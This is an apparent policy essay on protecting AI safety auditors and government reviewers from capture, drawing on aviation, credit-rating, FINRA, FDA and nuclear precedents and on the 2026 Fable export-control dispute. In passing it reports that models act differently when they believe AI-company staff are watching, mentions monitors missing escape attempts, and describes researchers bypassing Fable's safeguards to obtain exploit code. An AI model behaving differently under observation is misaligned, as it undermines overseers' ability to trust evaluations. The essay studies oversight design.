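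The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The auditors also reported a number that an engineer can measure again, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge whether an argument for a model's safety is convincing, and two honest experts can disagree about that. The experiment is most relevant to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as how often a monitoring system missed an escape attempt. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish violators, but no one can penalise a developer for a bad report under the White House Accord.

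### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than letting companies hire their own auditors. It lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify designs on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays them and controls their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, an automated system called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, Boeing staff discussed in 2013 how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed with their approach. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees in this role who responded said they had perceived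 potential undue pressure.

Delegation wasn't the only cause. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff about MCAS, so government employees with the same incomplete information might have made the same mistake. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system but gave the FAA a say over who represents it and prohibited managers from interfering with those representatives' work.

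An AI evaluator who works for METR has more protection than those Boeing employees because the developer doesn't set their salary. But evaluators can still depend on the developer for access. Apollo needs OpenAI to approve contacts and supply records, just as Boeing's representatives needed colleagues to tell them about design changes. If evaluators could contact a government agency directly, through a channel the developer couldn't monitor, they could report a missing document without first negotiating its publication.

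### When the borrower pays for the rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its competitor Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared once both did.

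The study doesn't show which set of ratings was more accurate, because investors may prefer ratings that are too strict. But the 2008 financial crisis showed that ratings could be badly wrong. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Faulty models and falling house prices explain some of this, but banks could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one.

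More competition among auditors may not make them more independent. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that credit ratings became more favourable to issuers and predicted defaults less well as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. If AI developers choose their auditors, having more to choose from could likewise make it easier to find a lenient one.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law replaced the board with a requirement to study the idea, and regulators never adopted it. Assigning auditors at random may therefore be easier to introduce for AI now, before an AI auditing industry is large enough to lobby against it.

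### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis has proposed an oversight body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, and their fees provide much of its budget. If a similar body selected and paid AI assessors, a developer could not dismiss one for writing a harsh report. The body could also pay salaries closer to the industry's than a government agency normally can.

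FINRA's record is mixed. It publishes information about individual brokers' misconduct, which makes misconduct easier to see, but many offenders stay in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used this information and found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who did found work in the industry within a year.

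FINRA also missed one of the largest frauds by a member. Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. They held back partly because they doubted that FINRA had authority over an offshore bank's products. This was a failure of jurisdiction and persistence, and doesn't by itself prove capture. An AI body would face similar doubts if it could inspect released models but not those a developer uses internally.

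FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few can threaten its budget, but an AI body would have far fewer members. If five frontier developers shared its cost equally, each would provide a fifth of its money, and any two could cause a crisis by withholding payment. The developers could also write standards that suited their own methods and apply them to new companies. Compulsory fees and a board without an industry majority would reduce both risks.

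Private bodies also face a constitutional limit. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that could block a model would need similar government review. Such a body might work well for hiring and paying assessors, but it would be a poor substitute for an official regulator.

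### Remedies when few people can do the audits

A right to publish is the easiest protection to introduce because it requires no additional auditors. The law could let assessors publish any safety finding after giving the developer a fixed period to request redactions. METR's terms with Anthropic are a good starting point, but when METR disputes a redaction, readers cannot tell who is right. An official who can see the full text should decide. The law should also require a company that withdraws from an assessment to say so publicly.

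Back-checks suit a small market because a second team needs to repeat only a sample of the work. If an auditor softened four factual findings in a year and officials rechecked one in five findings at random, the officials would have a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of checking at least one of the four. For this to work, developers would have to keep logs and saved versions of their models, and the checkers would have to copy the original test closely. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies (Krywko). A different result on a recheck might therefore reflect the model's behaviour rather than an auditor's dishonesty.

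Paying auditors from a common fund removes the link between a harsh report and an auditor's income. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion had to contribute 0.1 per cent of it, the fund would receive $100 million a year, enough for 400 evaluators at $250,000 each. Small developers would pay little because the fee would be based on revenue. Voluntary contributions would protect auditors' independence much less, since a dissatisfied company could stop paying.

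Random assignment is harder while few teams are qualified for each kind of audit. Goodfire specialises in the internal workings of models and SecureBio in biological risks, so it would be pointless to assign one the other's job. But a random draw between even two qualified teams would stop the developer from picking the more lenient one. Where only one team is qualified, an official should appoint it, and the developer should be able to object only to a real conflict of interest or a security problem.

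Compulsory rotation of whole auditing organisations should wait, because it would discard knowledge that takes months to acquire, and a replacement chosen by the developer would face the same pressure as the old auditor. Rotating individual evaluators makes more sense. American law already requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to rotate every five years, and embedded AI evaluators may need to move sooner because they work beside the same people every day. They would take confidential knowledge with them, so they would need a cooling-off period before joining a rival developer's project.

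Even without a new law, the signatories to the White House Accord could make it harder to punish an honest auditor. American public companies must announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the previous one. An AI developer could promise to do the same when it appoints its first auditor this month.

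## How can a government reviewer stay independent of companies and politicians?

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest that private auditors face. But without a legal right to test models, it still needs the developer's cooperation, and its political superiors can cut its budget, dismiss its head or keep its findings secret. Giving it more power over companies increases the risk of political misuse, because a president could punish or reward a developer through an agency that can stop a release.

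### What the American and British institutes can do

Neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute can compel developers to hand over models or follow its advice, so both rely on voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The British institute has nearly $90 million and more than three times the staff.

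According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their June models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The developers wrote those reports, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the quality of the two institutes' work.

Only the developer can give either institute the access it needs to test a model before release. The type of access also matters. Anthropic's June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Examiners need Fable to test those safeguards and judge whether the public version is safe, but without Mythos they can't easily learn what an attacker could do after getting past them. They also need enough time and some assurance that the developer will release the version they tested.

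In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for tests. This would help a poorly funded institute do more, but would also make it more dependent on the company it examines.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI would benefit from more money, partly because testing experts can easily earn more from private employers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but developers could still ignore it.

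CAISI has also had little protection from politicians. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

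By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry.

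### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

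At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

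Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence without first making a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk that the model would spread (S&P Global, 2026).

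*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account of the government's case from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and turn it into a working cyberweapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

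Anthropic disputed the danger, citing its own tests. It said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It later wrote that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but CAISI was no longer publishing assessments, so outsiders have only the company's summary of what the government's experts thought.

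That view seems to have mattered little. CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon could gain from a competitor's trouble because it sells AI models too, but it could also lose a lot as a major investor in Anthropic.

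### The request to OpenAI, and how both restrictions ended

Later in June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners (Raj, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*). Sam Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo described in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release, but said such a process should not become permanent.

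On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains. About 100 organisations regained access. The next day Curi reported that Lutnick and Bessent had helped calm the dispute, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to Fable's return.

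Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The company said the classifier stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The government also ended its restriction on GPT-5.6 within weeks, through informal negotiation (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

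### Do releases now need approval?

No general law requires a developer to get approval, and the June executive order expressly avoids creating such a requirement. The legal basis for what Commerce did is also uncertain. Under the export rules, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that users can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions.

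Rozenshtein considers the government's legal case plausible, at least for the weights. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June. Such lawsuits are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act excludes these decisions from ordinary judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

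In practice, a developer now takes a serious risk if it releases a powerful model over officials' objections. Kessler told Congress that companies know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary process. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the Super Intelligence Force, threatened to use export controls against developers that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

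Anthropic's position is closest to a conditional licence. In the letter that restored Fable, quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*, Lutnick recorded the company's agreement to work with the government on future model releases. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. For other developers, the evidence is official threats and one request that OpenAI accepted. Those are enough to influence a cautious company, but they don't show that every release needs approval.

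The Cato Institute objects that the government can act without publishing its reasons or meeting a fixed threshold, so a president could use these powers to help friends or punish a company for its opinions. Brad Carson, who heads the political group Public First, called the handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Half of his group's money had come from Anthropic, but legislators without that connection made similar complaints. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said private letters to companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

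It is harder to show that the government singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls. But officials soon restricted an OpenAI model that they considered equally capable, so a personal vendetta is a less complete explanation. They did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its own. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in the lead, so differences in treatment could affect competition.

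Political control differs from regulatory capture because it can happen without industry influence. But unwritten powers also make capture easier. A company that wants faster approval, or a longer wait for a competitor, need only persuade a few officials who don't have to explain their decision. It can win their goodwill by avoiding public criticism or offering free computing power, even if neither makes its model safer.

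### Fees and deadlines

If Congress won't provide enough money, a reviewer could charge developers. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the FDA promised to meet deadlines in return. Its target for most standard applications was 12 months and later fell to 10. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

A drug company pays its application fee whatever the FDA decides, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving a particular drug. The industry exerts its influence mainly every five years, when the law behind the fees expires and the FDA negotiates new targets with companies before Congress renews it. An AI reviewer could depend on fees even more than the FDA does. If CAISI charged $2 million for each of 24 reviews a year and kept its $10 million from Congress, fees would provide 83 per cent of its income. If Congress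 set the fee by formula, with no expiry date, developers would have fewer chances to bargain over how reviews work.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that faster drug reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

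But the deadlines also changed how officials made decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. At that ratio, if companies withdrew 2 per cent of other drugs, they would withdraw about 10 per cent of those approved near a deadline.

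The estimate is very imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare. FDA officials also disputed some of the data, and the researchers published corrections but stood by their conclusion. The later *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and other colleagues, 2012) again linked last-minute approvals to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines had cut short the final deliberations, when officials consult outside experts and decide how to warn doctors.

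A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, but under the American AI Security Act, a missed deadline would generally allow the developer to release its model. To avoid that, NSA officials might rush out a weak recommendation, as the drug studies suggest. Worried officials might instead recommend sweeping restrictions on the last day, which would be hard on a new entrant whose model they hadn't had time to understand.

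American law has set two kinds of deadline for reviewing new chemicals. Before 2016, a company could usually start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't acted within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision on each chemical, and to refund the company's fee if it was late. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had typically finished fewer than a tenth of these reviews within 90 days. Companies had to wait for the late decisions, whereas the old rule would usually have let them go ahead.

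An AI law could let the reviewer miss the first deadline only if a named senior official published a reason. It could also allow a short extension if tests had found a specific danger. If the review was still unfinished after that, a limited release to selected users would be safer than full permission and less damaging to the developer than an open-ended delay. Officials would need to publish criteria for choosing those users. Otherwise, they could repeat the GPT-5.6 arrangement. The reviewer would also need enough examiners for these rules to keep working.

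### Does the revolving door weaken enforcement?

Regulators who hope for a job in the industry might go easy on future employers. But they might also investigate harder to show employers how skilled they are.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More people moved between regulators and the private sector, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. If banks had mainly rewarded leniency with jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was light. The researchers thought it more likely that complicated rules and strict enforcement raised the value of people who understood regulation. They also found that the most qualified regulators left sooner, so an agency can lose expertise even if nobody does a favour for a future employer.

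In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers in 284 civil cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended companies against the agency had generally been tougher in their enforcement work, based on measures such as how much money the agency recovered and whether it charged the chief executive. But the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, so the overall result doesn't rule out leniency by some lawyers who move to these firms.

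AI evaluators may face a stronger temptation than those lawyers did. A lawyer can choose among many law firms and rarely joins a company they sued. An evaluator who specialises in frontier models may have only a few potential private employers and have examined all of them. Developers may still want to hire people who are good at finding faults, so the risk is probably greatest for senior officials who can block a release or close a case.

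A waiting period before joining a developer would reduce this temptation but also make recruitment harder. If an evaluator could earn an extra $300,000 a year at a developer, a two-year ban would cost them $600,000. Kratsios wants experts to join CAISI for short "tours of duty", and few would do so if a ban like that followed. The law could reserve the long ban for senior officials and keep other staff away from decisions about their past and prospective employers.

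### Examiners who work inside a bank

Large American banks have long had government examiners working in their offices. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. He interviewed about two dozen of its staff for his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*. They said that staff deferred too much to banks, were reluctant to contradict superiors, and watered down warnings in search of consensus. One manager said he had seen capture set in within his first three weeks on the job.

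Interviews after a disaster can exaggerate its most obvious cause, and Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues found that more closely supervised banks had fewer bad loans, which suggests that close contact can be worth the risk of capture. Beim's evidence is more useful on what happens after an examiner finds a problem. He recommended hiring people willing to disagree and encouraging them to speak up.

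The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. She said her managers had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court rejected her lawsuit because the law she relied on didn't cover her claim.

Government evaluators who work inside AI companies would benefit from also having an office elsewhere, where a second team could read their raw findings. Evaluators could also record disagreements that managers are not allowed to delete. These steps might delay each serious finding by a few days. Moving evaluators out of the companies altogether would do more harm than this delay, because they would lose the conversations that help them decide which records to request.

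### More than one reviewer

Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues compared the ratings that both gave to the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures.

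The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. State examiners gave more weight to local economic conditions and sometimes had fewer resources. An official who worries about a state's economy may see leniency as good policy. A Californian reviewer could feel similar pressure about AI because the industry matters to the state budget.

Fixed turns made this leniency detectable. Competition between regulators has the opposite effect if companies can choose which one supervises them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for more lenient supervision. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

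If CAISI and the NSA took turns leading reviews of a developer's models, Congress could treat a large gap between their findings as a sign of weakness or political pressure in one of them. The developer would have to prepare for two sets of methods, and each agency would need staff for every kind of test. The British institute already provides a partial check that the White House doesn't control, but it depends on American companies for access to their models and could lose it.

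### Separating promotion from safety

In 1954, Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission two conflicting jobs, which were to help create a private nuclear power industry and to make sure that the industry was safe. The commission set up a separate regulatory staff in 1961, but the same commissioners still oversaw both jobs. In the early 1970s, hearings about emergency cooling systems showed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the safety rules, and critics argued that it was protecting the industry it had helped to build.

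The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC inherited much of its staff and many of its rules from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's decisions.

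Critics later made the opposite complaint about the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, saying it made nuclear power too slow and expensive. It approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that regulation doesn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Its separate status also didn't protect it from the White House. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in 2025.

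CAISI is in a similar position to the old commission's safety staff, because it belongs to a department whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments. Defense also buys AI models and has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so a move there would replace one conflict of interest with another. The British institute is part of the government's technology department. Ministers gave the institute its present name in February 2025, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

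Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. That would separate the two jobs, but the agency would compete with CAISI for a small number of specialists. Congress could keep more expertise by moving CAISI's staff into the agency together, with their own budget and the right to publish. The nuclear example suggests that the agency should also recruit some leaders from outside, so that the staff's old attitudes don't carry over.

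### Reasons and appeals

When a regulator doesn't publish its reasons, the public often has to rely on the company's account. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA (2015) compared 61 letters in which the agency had declined to approve a drug with the companies' announcements about them. The companies issued no press release about 18 per cent of the letters. Overall, their releases mentioned only 14 per cent of the points the FDA had made. An agency that approves or blocks a model should therefore publish its own summary of the evidence.

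Details of how to bypass a safeguard could help attackers, so the agency would have to leave some things out of what it publishes. Preparing a version that is safe to publish would take examiners away from testing. But the government could at least have published the standard that Fable failed to meet and a comparison with other models, since the main dispute was whether weaker models could do the same thing.

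A published standard can also favour companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with legislators. Critics doubted the government would ever meet the bill's standard for blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Congress should test any proposed standard on past releases to see which ones it would have stopped.

Published reasons are a stronger check if someone can challenge them. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to allow sales of an emergency contraceptive without a prescription or an age limit. She published her reasons, and campaigners challenged them in court. In 2013, 16 months after her decision, a federal judge found that it had been political and had no good justification.

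AI cases would need a faster court, with judges who can see classified evidence. Emergency orders could also expire quickly. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. The same limit on the Fable controls would have required the government to justify them on 26 June, and any serious danger would have been a good reason for an extension. The extra work would fall mainly on the agency's best technical staff, who would have to prepare evidence while conducting tests.

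### Expiry dates and a voice for the public

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. After deregulating the airlines, Congress used one to close the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984. For AI, an expiry date could remove an obsolete threshold before incumbents learned to use it against entrants. But developers would know when to lobby for weaker rules, as drug companies do every five years. The safety duties could stay in force while only the compute thresholds and emergency powers expired, so that a deadlocked Congress wouldn't end all oversight by accident.

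Public-interest groups can notice when officials and companies have begun to share the same assumptions. Congress now requires the FDA to meet patient and consumer groups at least monthly while it negotiates fees with the industry, and to publish minutes of the industry meetings. In Carpenter and Moss's volume, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz concluded that programmes giving consumers representatives in American insurance regulation can reduce the risk of capture, though much depends on their design.

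Most such groups couldn't take part in a review of classified tests. The secret court that oversees American intelligence surveillance offers a partial solution. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside experts, most of them lawyers with security clearances, whom judges can ask to argue for privacy and civil liberties in important cases. An AI reviewer could appoint similar advocates for public safety and for competition, and let them question a waiver or an unusually long delay. They would need their own technical staff to avoid depending on the developer and the agency for the facts.
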